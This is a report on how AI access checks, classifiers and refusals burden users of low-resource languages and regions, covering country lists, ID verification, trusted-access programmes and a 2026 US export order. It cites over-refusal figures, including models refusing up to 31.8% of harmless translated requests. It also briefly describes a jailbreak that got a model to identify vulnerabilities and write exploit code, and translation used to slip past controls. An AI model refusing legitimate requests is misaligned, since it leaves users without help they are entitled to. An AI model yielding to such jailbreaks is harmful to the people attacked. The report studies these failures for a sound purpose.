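# How AI safety controls affect users in low-resource languages and regions

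## What are the safety controls, and who are the users in question?

AI safety controls are the measures that companies and governments use to limit misuse of AI models. To restrict who can use a model, providers check a customer's country, phone number, payment card or identity documents. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, and run separate programs, called filters or classifiers, that block dangerous text in a user's input or the model's output. Companies have done most of their safety training and testing in English. Since at least 2023, researchers have measured how these controls work in other languages, and the results vary by model and by control.

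### From sign-up to answer

Suppose a developer in Kano, in northern Nigeria, wants to build a Hausa-language advice service for farmers. About 77 million people in Nigeria, Niger and neighbouring countries speak Hausa, according to *AFRIGUARD*, a safety dataset for ten African languages (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). The developer plans to rent a model through an API, the interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The checks in this example are ones that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had in place in late 2026.

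The first control is a country check. OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API, and it can block or suspend accounts that connect from anywhere else. Nigeria is on the list. OpenAI gives no reasons with the list, and a country could be missing because of sanctions law, business judgement or fear of misuse.

Next the developer needs a mobile number to create a first API key, the password that a program uses to reach the model. OpenAI sends a code by SMS or, in Nigeria and eleven other countries, by WhatsApp. A developer in neighboring Niger would have only SMS. OpenAI does not accept landlines or internet-based numbers because, according to its *What does phone verification look like?*, they turn up more often in fraud and abuse.

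Payment also serves as a location check. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company blocks customers whose payment method comes from a country not on its supported list. A Nigerian card meets that rule but can still fail. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *I am unable to make payments for Open AI API in Nigeria*, a user describes trying for more than three weeks to pay with virtual cards from two payment companies, Chipper Cash and Eversend. The Eversend card worked for a ChatGPT subscription but then failed for the API. One post cannot show how common this is, and the failure may have come from the card issuer or payment processor and been unrelated to safety.

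A developer with an API key and a working card can use some models but perhaps not all of them. OpenAI requires identity verification for certain products and models, checking a person or organisation against official documents, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, applicants need an original, physical, unexpired government ID from a supported country, a device that can photograph it clearly, and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI does not accept photocopies or digital IDs. A business may also have to provide registration papers or a tax number. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had, but OpenAI will not manually override the result. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, for a similar check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check is meant to prevent abuse, enforce the company's usage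 policies and meet legal obligations. Some providers also offer trusted access programmes, such as OpenAI's for the life sciences, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

An input filter sorts the farmers' questions by risk as they arrive. The filter is often a guardrail model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. OpenAI has run one on requests since the release of GPT-5, and it currently acts mainly on suspicious biology and chemistry. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. If the developer attaches a code for the individual user to each request, OpenAI can block that user instead, but it cannot currently lift a block on an individual user. This is a practical worry for a farm service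 because questions about pesticides and fertiliser could resemble the chemistry requests that the filter is meant to catch.

The developer can also run a filter. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API or a custom filter that the developer builds. Two parties may therefore screen the same Hausa sentence with different tools.

Even if a question passes the earlier checks, the model may still decline to answer it. In the strict sense, a refusal is when the model itself declines to help because of its training. A jailbreak is a prompt whose wording gets around that training. Developers can also change which questions a model declines. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training that allows more cautious refusals for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A mistaken flag at an earlier stage could therefore lead the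 model to refuse more of a user's questions.

The last control acts on the answer. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a response before its first word or partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists what triggers them: cyber harm, biological harm, help for competing AI developers, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for everything else. For four of the five, Anthropic warns that harmless work can also be blocked. The developer can have another Claude model retry most blocked requests. Anthropic's documentation calls these blocks "refusals", although a filter, not the model, makes the decision. The distinction matters because the filter and the model may differ greatly in how well they handle Hausa. OpenAI holds back some answers on biology and cybersecurity while it runs a further check. If a legitimate request fails that check, OpenAI's *Additional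 safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that the user narrow the request, or contact support if the blocks continue.

### Low-resource languages and low-resource regions

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few AI datasets. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that the term does not imply few speakers. Hausa, for example, is a low-resource language with 77 million speakers.

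A widely used scale from Joshi and colleagues' *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) sorts languages into six classes by how much plain text and labelled text they have. Labelled text consists of examples that people have marked up for training or testing software. Class 0, the "Left-Behinds", has almost no text of either kind. Class 2 languages, the "Hopefuls", have a small set of labelled text and a research community. Class 4 languages have about as much plain text as class 5 languages but less labelled text. Class 5 languages, the "Winners", dominate online. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts most African languages, including Swahili, in classes 0 to 2.

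That scale is six years old, and some languages have probably moved since. The share of websites in a language is a cruder but more recent measure. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of sites on 15 August 2026. For the same day, W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026) puts Hausa below 0.1%. Neither figure includes the Hausa that people write in messages and on social media, so web share better reflects what a model had to learn from than how much people use the language. MADLAD, a large multilingual collection of web text, holds about 630 megabytes of Hausa according to Azime and colleagues. That is roughly eight bytes per speaker, the length of a short word. The number of speakers does not reliably predict the amount of text. Oromo has 37 million speakers and 88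 megabytes, while Shona has 11 million speakers and 266 megabytes.

A low-resource region is a place where many people lack official documents, bank cards, reliable internet or locally built AI services. Low-resource languages are often, but not always, spoken in such regions. A Hausa speaker in London with a British passport and bank card can sign up as easily as the neighbours, but may have trouble when typing in Hausa, which meets the same filters and model as it would from a farmer near Kano. An English speaker in rural Malawi is more likely to have trouble signing up. Malawi is on OpenAI's country list but not among the countries where codes can be sent by WhatsApp, so the phone check depends on an SMS arriving, and the card and photo ID checks come after that. Anyone who passes these checks can write in English, the language in which companies have tested their controls most.

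The developer in Kano may face both sets of problems. Writing to the model in English would avoid some of the language problems during development, but would not help farmers who write only Hausa.

### Counting the errors

In this made-up example, a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in Hausa, with no filters on, and sorts the responses.

| | Model refuses | Model gives the help requested | Answer is garbled or off the point |
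|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 70 | 12 | 18 |
| 100 harmless requests | 9 | 71 | 20 |

The 12 harmful requests that the model helped with are false negatives, meaning harmful content that the control let through, so the attack success rate is 12%. The 9 harmless requests that the model refused are false positives, and the over-refusal rate is 9%. The same terms apply to filters, but when several controls run in sequence, a false negative at the input filter is not yet a successful attack, because the model may still refuse the request.

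The right-hand column falls outside both rates. Azime and colleagues call these cases incidental non-assistance, meaning that the model fails to help because it handles the language badly, not because it refuses. They found this often in responses to African-language prompts. On the harmful row, 18 requests failed this way, and a tester who counts only harmful answers will attribute those failures to the safety controls. On the harmless row, the user went without help 29 times in 100, but the over-refusal rate includes only 9 of those cases.

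Neither rate means much without the other, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured both with matched requests. They replaced the phrase that made a request harmful with an empty slot, translated the rest, and filled the slot once with a harmful term and once with a harmless one. The two resulting sentences were nearly identical but opposite in intent. Across 60 languages, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful help on 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Olmo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave harmful help more often (13.7%) but refused fewer harmless requests (4.6%). Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had low rates of both, at 0.4% and 3.5%, so reducing harmful help does not always require more over-refusal. The over-refusal figures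 may be too high, because people who knew the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample they reviewed.

### Three burdens and the claim under test

The controls can burden users in three ways. Country, phone, payment and identity checks can shut them out. The filters and the model can refuse harmless requests. They can also let harmful output through, which leaves people less protected.

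A filter that works poorly in a language will tend to be both too strict and too lax with the people who use it. For example, a filter might give each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and block everything above 50. If harmful requests in English mostly score above 80 and harmless ones below 20, it makes few mistakes. If its scores are less accurate in Hausa, both kinds of request may bunch around the middle, so it blocks some harmless requests and allows some harmful ones. Raising the cut-off to 60 would allow more of both. Reducing both errors together requires a filter that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Hausa. Real filters may still make mostly one kind of error. Among the guardrail models that Azime and colleagues tested in African languages, some mostly missed harm and others mostly flagged safe text.

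Weaker protection in a language can harm the people who speak it, as when a farmer receives dangerous advice about a pesticide or a model writes incitement against a community in its local language. But an English speaker can also run a harmful request through a translation tool to get past the controls, and the victims may have no connection with the language used. A high attack success rate in Hausa is therefore evidence of a weak control, but is not enough to show that Hausa speakers are harmed by it.

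This report tests the claim that these burdens fall hardest on low-resource users, meaning people who write in low-resource languages or live in low-resource regions. Lucas and colleagues defend the part about language, using the term "Dual Curse" for the combination of more harmful output and less useful help.

Access checks would disadvantage low-resource regions if people with legitimate purposes failed them more often there than elsewhere. OpenAI's list of supported countries is some evidence against this, since it leaves out China and Russia, whose main languages have abundant digital text, and includes Niger, Malawi and South Sudan.

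To compare refusals and harmful output across languages, researchers need to give the same model the same requests in several languages and count garbled answers separately. Testing only English and Hausa is not enough, because if German did as badly as Hausa, the problem would be that English is privileged, and scarcity of data would explain little. The data-scarcity explanation would also be weaker if the gap changed direction from model to model, and there is some sign that it does. Olmo gave harmful help on none of the original English requests that Neuwinger and colleagues used, but on 13.7% after translation. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% after translation. Part of Llama's apparent improvement could be incidental non-assistance, such as garbled answers, which an attack success rate does not separate from refusals.

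The main figures behind the Dual Curse are also old. They come from tests of GPT-4 that Shen and colleagues published in 2024, and a gap in that model is weak evidence of what the farmers near Kano would encounter now.

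## Which countries and nationalities are shut out of AI services?

The developer in Kano passed the first check because Nigeria is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. Syria is not on the list, so a developer in Damascus would have been refused whatever she planned to build. Country lists exclude people by location, but in June 2026 the US government barred people from two models by nationality, wherever they lived. Access to the most capable models for security work is even more restricted, because AI companies give them only to people and organisations they have vetted.

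### How companies enforce the lists

According to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, people outside the supported countries see an error when they try to sign up or create an API key. OpenAI may also suspend the account of anyone who offers access outside those countries, so a firm in Jordan could lose its account for selling an OpenAI-based app to customers in Syria.

To log in to Claude, users must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Anthropic supports Uganda but not South Sudan, so a South Sudanese refugee in Kampala who has kept her South Sudanese number can't log in, and neither can a Ugandan aid worker posted to Juba. Anthropic also has a separate list of supported billing locations, so a card can be rejected because of where it is billed.

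A company can also be denied access because of who owns it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bans any firm in which companies based in unsupported regions hold a majority stake, even through intermediaries, wherever the firm itself operates. Anthropic aimed the rule at Chinese companies with subsidiaries abroad, but as worded it would also apply to the Nairobi subsidiary of a Sudanese bank.

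Other companies' software can also enforce the restriction. A change to the code editor Zed, *Authorize access to language model providers based on country*, copied Anthropic's list of supported countries into the program as a set of country codes. If Anthropic adds a country, an app that works this way will keep blocking people there until its developers update their copy.

Google's restrictions have been less complete. On Colab, a service that runs code on Google's machines, Google has applied them based on the machine's location rather than the user's. Google also suggests that people outside its supported countries try the same models through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so they may still have access.

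### Poverty or politics?

If companies were excluding countries because they are poor, the poorest should be missing most often. We can check this using the World Bank's income groups. In its 2026 fiscal year, the World Bank defined low-income economies as those with national income of $1,135 or less per person. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries moved up a group in July 2026 and none moved down. One of the six, Togo, left the low-income group. That leaves 24 low-income economies when the moves are applied to the country list in *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), maintained by ACPE, a US accreditor of pharmacy schools.

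The counts below compare the World Bank groups with the lists for OpenAI's API and Google's Gemini API as of June 2026, and with the April 2026 list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*

| Income group | Missing from OpenAI's list | Missing from Anthropic's list | Missing from Google's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (24 economies) | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Lower-middle (46) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Upper-middle (59) | 5 | 6 | 4 |

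OpenAI supports 22 of the 24 low-income economies, Google 21 and Anthropic 13. All three leave out North Korea and Syria. Google and Anthropic also leave out Afghanistan, and Anthropic leaves out the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen as well.

The table has no row for high-income economies because the World Bank counts territories such as Guam separately and the companies mostly don't. But Russia and Hong Kong are both high-income, and neither is on any of the three lists.

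Poverty does not explain which countries OpenAI excludes. The company leaves out about 8% of low-income economies and about 8% of upper-middle-income ones. The excluded upper-middle-income economies are Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran and Kosovo, and all but Kosovo are under some form of US sanctions or export restriction. Counting people instead of countries weakens the poverty explanation further, because China alone has more people than all 24 low-income economies combined.

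Google's list appears to cover everywhere on Earth with a few exceptions taken out, since it includes even Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island. It leaves out French Polynesia but includes France, Réunion and New Caledonia, so the omission looks more like an oversight than a policy.

Anthropic's list, by contrast, leaves out 46% of low-income economies but only 10% of upper-middle-income ones. Still, sanctions and conflict fit the omissions better than poverty does. All eleven of the missing low-income countries have been under UN or US sanctions of some kind since 2015, and so have Libya, Myanmar and Nicaragua, which Anthropic also leaves out. Poverty doesn't seem to be the criterion, because Anthropic supports Burundi, Malawi and Madagascar, which are among the poorest countries in the world.

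Sanctions don't fully explain which countries Anthropic leaves out. The US has also had sanctions programmes for Iraq and Lebanon, and both are on the list. Many of these sanctions target named commanders or arms sales, and wouldn't stop a company from selling chatbot subscriptions to ordinary residents. OpenAI and Google are subject to the same US laws, yet OpenAI serves nine of the eleven countries and Google serves eight. So US law probably doesn't force Anthropic to leave most of them out, though a cautious legal department might prefer to.

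In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as the reasons for its regional restrictions, then discusses China in detail. It argues that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to train rival models. This argument does not obviously apply to Mali or the Central African Republic.

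Some rich countries have also had to wait for access. When Anthropic opened Claude to users in 95 countries in 2023, VentureBeat reported that Canada was not among them. Google's chatbot was also unavailable in Canada at the time. Both companies now list Canada as a supported country.

A nurse in Bukavu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, can't open a Claude account, whatever the reason for the restriction. Anthropic's list of supported countries is evidence that access checks affect low-resource regions most, while OpenAI's and Google's lists mostly aren't. Ethiopia, home to most of the world's Oromo speakers, also fits this claim about Anthropic's list, since OpenAI and Google support the country and Anthropic does not. The table omits Ethiopia because it currently has no World Bank income group.

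### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos lacked the cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software.

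Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

US export controls can apply to people inside the country because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export, known as a "deemed export". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls against a particular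 frontier model.

The trigger was a report about a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about such weaknesses. It also said the Commerce Department had cited a risk of diversion, meaning the technology could reach people who were not supposed to have it.

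Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. In its later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

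The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export either model, including for deemed exports. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

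The settlement inconvenienced users everywhere, because Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The order provides little evidence either way on whether controls burden the poor most, because it treated a Swiss banker and a Malawian student alike. It does show how exposed both are to decisions made in Washington. A company in Zurich or Lilongwe that had built its product on Fable got no notice of the order and had no say in it.

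### What checking nationality would take

The checks that the developer in Kano passed could not have enforced the order as written. Phone numbers, payment cards and internet addresses show roughly where someone is, but the order depended on citizenship. It covered a Nigerian living in Boston and exempted an American living in Lagos. Many identity checks wouldn't establish citizenship either. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as proof of identity for its security programme, and a licence often doesn't show the holder's citizenship.

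The problem is worse when people use a model indirectly, either as employees or customers of a firm that reaches it through an API or through software that picks a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the two models, including through automated workflows. A US firm with software engineers in Nairobi would have to check its own staff, and an API provider can't do that from the outside.

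Providers may now want to build a nationality check in case another order comes. That would spare Americans the next shutdown, but it could leave foreigners worse off. In June, every American customer of Fable had a reason to want the order lifted quickly. If a similar order cut off only foreigners, it might last longer because fewer voters would notice. The check would also require proof of citizenship, which many people in low-resource regions don't have.

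### Who gets the less restricted models?

Two months before the order, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for cybersecurity, because it judged the model too useful to attackers for general release. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected defenders through a trusted access programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All the named partners have their headquarters in the United States.

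About 50 organisations had access at first. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The nearest thing to a public breakdown by country comes from press reports that Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes. A person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the new group included organisations in these 14 countries:

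- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea
- Canada

India is the only country on the list that isn't high-income. The list includes no African or Latin American countries, but it is incomplete and doesn't give the number of organisations in each country.

How Anthropic chose its partners partly explains the pattern. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A bank or power company in Malawi, a country of around 20 million, could never meet that standard, however badly an attack would hurt the people who depend on it. Friendly relations with Washington may also have mattered. But wealth and good relations didn't guarantee quick entry. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating its terms in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic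 scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

Countries without access still get some of the benefit. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a fix to widely used software protects a bank in Lilongwe as much as one in London, if someone installs it. But these fixes don't help with software that a local firm wrote for one national bank.

Anthropic said it started small because, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model widely. It also required partners to meet its security standards before getting access. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to eventually need such tools, and said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach "much further".

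Since then Anthropic has moved from choosing partners to taking applications. Under rules updated in October 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, with higher tiers allowing riskier work.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
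| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The lowest tier is fairly open. An independent researcher needs a paid plan, a description of the work and an identity check much like OpenAI's. An organisation must also give its registration number and attest to certain security practices, such as replacing its API keys at least every seven days. Applicants don't need professional certificates at this level. A security team at a bank in Malawi could plausibly meet these requirements.

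To qualify for the Red Team tier, a company testing its own systems must document its security programme with an international security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a scheme that has been running for at least 12 months and pays outsiders for finding flaws. Large companies in rich countries are more likely to have these already. A specialist testing firm can qualify more easily, since one recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability can be enough. A small firm in Nairobi with one very good researcher might qualify that way. Without such a credit or another recognised listing, it would need at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security certificates and recent evidence of client work.

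Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the highest tier. A power company in Pakistan that wants to test its own grid with Claude would therefore face a review involving a foreign government.

Approval covers only an organisation's own security work unless Anthropic separately approves services to customers. This may matter a lot in poorer countries, where a small bank is more likely to hire outside help than to have its own security team. Under an approved managed service, the bank would receive reports that the security firm's staff had reviewed, but it could not query the model itself. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers query it directly.

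The country list still applies, so a researcher in Kinshasa or Addis Ababa could have an excellent record and still be unable to open an ordinary Claude account.

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and planned to give a small number of researchers from life science organisations a version without those restrictions. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic later opened a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for vetted individuals and organisations alongside Mythos 5.1. For a laboratory working on malaria or cassava disease, access to that programme could matter more than access to any of the cybersecurity tiers.

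OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added tiers for people who further proved they were defenders. It now takes applications through *Request Daybreak Access*, which asks companies and security practitioners for extra identification and a description of their professional use. OpenAI concedes that this won't prevent all misuse. Like Anthropic, it promises to widen access in steps, and SecurityBrief Asia reported that it would do so as it learned from participants. OpenAI's country list is longer than Anthropic's, so the researcher in Kinshasa can at least open an account before the vetting starts.

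## Who fails the identity and payment checks?

A researcher in Kinshasa would start OpenAI's vetting by photographing her ID card. OpenAI and Anthropic also ask some ordinary customers for ID. An applicant needs a document that the company accepts, a phone that can photograph it and sometimes a selfie that software can match to the ID photo. Paying customers also need a card that works abroad. People in low-resource regions are more likely to lack the document and the card. But many of them are also offline, which keeps them from using AI before any of these checks do.

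### OpenAI's check, step by step

OpenAI does not list the models that require verification. In its instructions, it refers to "certain products, features, models, or programs" and names only Ads, for which it checks the business but not the person. Developers find out when they are asked to verify. According to the forum post *Organization could not be verified*, this happened to one developer in 2025 when trying to use o3, then among OpenAI's strongest models.

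OpenAI's identity check starts with a document, which can be a passport, driving licence, national ID card, residence permit or employment authorisation card. It must be undamaged, show the holder's full name, date of birth and an unobstructed photo, and come from a supported country. A Syrian engineer living in Amman therefore can't use her Syrian passport, even though OpenAI supports Jordan. She would need a Jordanian residence permit or a similar document. A refugee certificate from the United Nations would not qualify, because no government issued it.

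A reply to the o3 post explains that OpenAI, like Anthropic, leaves the checking of documents and selfies to the firm Persona.

When OpenAI announced its ID check in 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, ever, and further attempts may lead to a block. A freelance developer in Nairobi who builds apps for five small clients can use her ID for only one of them, and each of the other four needs someone else with an acceptable document.

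OpenAI's business check requires the organisation's name to match official records exactly. The applicant gives a registered or operating address, along with any registration papers or tax number, and may have to prove her authority to act for the organisation. OpenAI may compare these details with public registers and screen the organisation for risk. A registered firm in Lagos can probably pass, but an unregistered phone-repair stall there has no papers to submit.

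If an applicant fails the check, OpenAI gives no further details of the decision. Only some applicants can retry or appeal, depending on the notice they receive.

### How Anthropic and Google differ

Anthropic is also vague about when it asks for verification, saying it does so in "a few use cases", including when someone tries to use certain capabilities and during routine integrity checks. Its document rules are similar to OpenAI's, but it accepts IDs from "most countries" without saying which it excludes. Organisations give a legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on their behalf also shows ID.

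The biggest difference is what happens after a failure. Anthropic allows several attempts, suggests better lighting or a different document, and offers a form to people who run out of attempts. That should help many applicants whose photo was blurry, but it won't help anyone whose only ID is a worn card.

Verification can also lead to someone losing an existing account. In one version of its instructions, Anthropic lists an unsupported location among the reasons it may ban an account after verification. A student who managed to create her account from Addis Ababa could lose all access to Claude, whereas if she failed OpenAI's check, she would be denied only the extra models.

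Google has relied more on billing. In 2025 developers in supported countries could use some Gemini models through its API for free without a billing account, and they got higher limits once they set one up. Google could improve its products using what most developers on the free service submitted. It can also ask for identity documents to confirm a customer's payment profile.

### People without an ID

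More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births nobody registered, which leaves at most about 400 million adults. Most live in poorer countries. About 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have official proof of identity, compared with close to all adults in most other regions.

The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) is the best source on who these adults are. It draws on surveys of about 145,000 people in 141 economies, most of them done in 2024. Fewer than 70% of adults have ID in eight African countries: the Republic of Congo, Guinea, Mozambique, Niger, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda. In several of these countries, women are less likely than men to have ID. In Niger, 43% of women have it, compared with 63% of men.

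These adults mostly lack ID because it is hard to get. In Guinea, Mozambique and Sierra Leone, at least half of those without ID said it cost too much, and at least half said the office was too far away. In Guinea and Togo, more than 60% lacked the papers they needed to apply. The missing paper may well be a birth certificate, which at least 90 countries require from everyone who registers, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*.

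People without ID can also be stopped well before OpenAI asks for it. Many countries require ID to buy a SIM card, and 79% of Ugandans without ID said they had trouble getting a SIM. Some people get round this by using someone else's. Across low- and middle-income countries, 23% of phone owners have a SIM in another person's name, and in Tanzania, Nepal and Jordan the share is above 40%. A borrowed SIM can probably receive the code that OpenAI sends before it issues a first API key. But OpenAI does not let users change the number on an account, which is a problem if the person who registered the SIM wants it back.

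The ID figures overstate the share of people whom AI companies shut out, because many people without ID don't use the internet. In Niger, nearly half of adults have no ID, but only 16% of adults had used the internet in the previous three months, so the check could exclude at most 16%. The real share is probably much smaller, because people without ID tend to be poorer, rural and less educated, and so less likely to be online. The survey data could be used to count the internet users without ID in each country, but the World Bank's published tables give the two figures separately.

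The ID figures could also understate how many people would fail the checks, because the survey counts anyone who has an ID, even if the ID has expired, has an unreadable photo or would not scan. At least 14 countries issue their national ID on paper. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject temporary paper IDs, and neither explains whether it accepts permanent ones.

A digital ID doesn't help either, because both companies require the physical document. In Turkey, 53% of adults have used their national ID on a phone or computer to confirm their identity online, according to slides by Eichholtzer for the World Bank's identification programme. They would still need the physical card. The rule may catch some forgers, since a screenshot is easier to edit than a card, but it also means governments can't solve the problem by moving their citizens to digital ID.

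### Phones and cameras

The next requirement is a camera. A basic phone can make calls, send texts and move mobile money, but it can't run a web page that photographs an ID. Basic phones outnumber smartphones in 18 of the economies in the World Bank's survey, of which 17 are in Sub-Saharan Africa and the other is Bangladesh. An estimated 3.4 billion people also lack mobile internet, according to Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap*.

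Requiring a smartphone excludes few people who could otherwise use a chatbot, because nearly all adults who use the internet go online with one. The exceptions are people who share a phone or work on an office computer. Anthropic has at times also accepted a webcam, which would help those on office computers.

People with basic phones may still depend on somebody else's verification. Suppose the developer in Kano offers her farming advice by text message. The farmers don't go through OpenAI's checks themselves, but if she needs a model that requires verification and she fails it, her service can't give them access to that model. One rejection could affect thousands of people who wouldn't be included in any count of rejected applicants.

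Applicants who have a camera may still not get a usable picture. Government Executive (2023) reported that in an earlier test by the US Department of Homeland Security, most errors came from cameras that adjusted poorly to dark skin and, to a lesser extent, to very light skin. Officials said the face-matching software had improved drastically. If that is right, a cheap phone in a dim room could be a bigger obstacle for a Malawian applicant than a biased matching algorithm.

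### When the software rejects the right person

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, ran the most useful public test of the whole process. Between August 2023 and April 2024, it recruited 3,991 people across the United States and its territories. They used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. All the applicants were supposed to be genuine, and staff reviewed each transaction by hand to keep fraud out of the results. Every rejection therefore counted as an error, whether it came from the photo, the document check, the test for a live person or the face match.

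In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) report each product's results under a code name. They compared the rejection rate for each race, gender, age and skin-tone group with the product's overall rate. They resampled the participants 1,000 times to work out how far a group's rate could differ by chance, and counted only larger gaps as differences.

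| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range that counted as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with darker skin (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

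Even the best product rejected about one genuine person in ten, and the worst rejected more than half. The choice of product therefore mattered more than race did. Hedgehog rejected people from every group at similarly high rates, and a Black applicant would have done far better with Dingo.

Dingo's results are still evidence of a real disadvantage. It rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and more than 21.3% of people with the four darkest of ten skin tones. The other products may have smaller gaps that this test could not detect. Only 576 participants were in the darkest group, and the ranges are wide. Badger could have rejected 22% of them, against 14.3% overall, and still been within its range. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to their upper limits for this group.

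Fatima and colleagues did not report how well each product caught fraud. A product can reject fewer genuine people simply by being easier to fool, so Marmot may not be the best choice for a company worried about misuse. False acceptances also matter in face matching. A 2019 study by the US standards agency NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups, and that the larger gaps were in false positives, which in an ID check means accepting someone else's face. These errors make people in the affected group easier to impersonate but do not lock them out.

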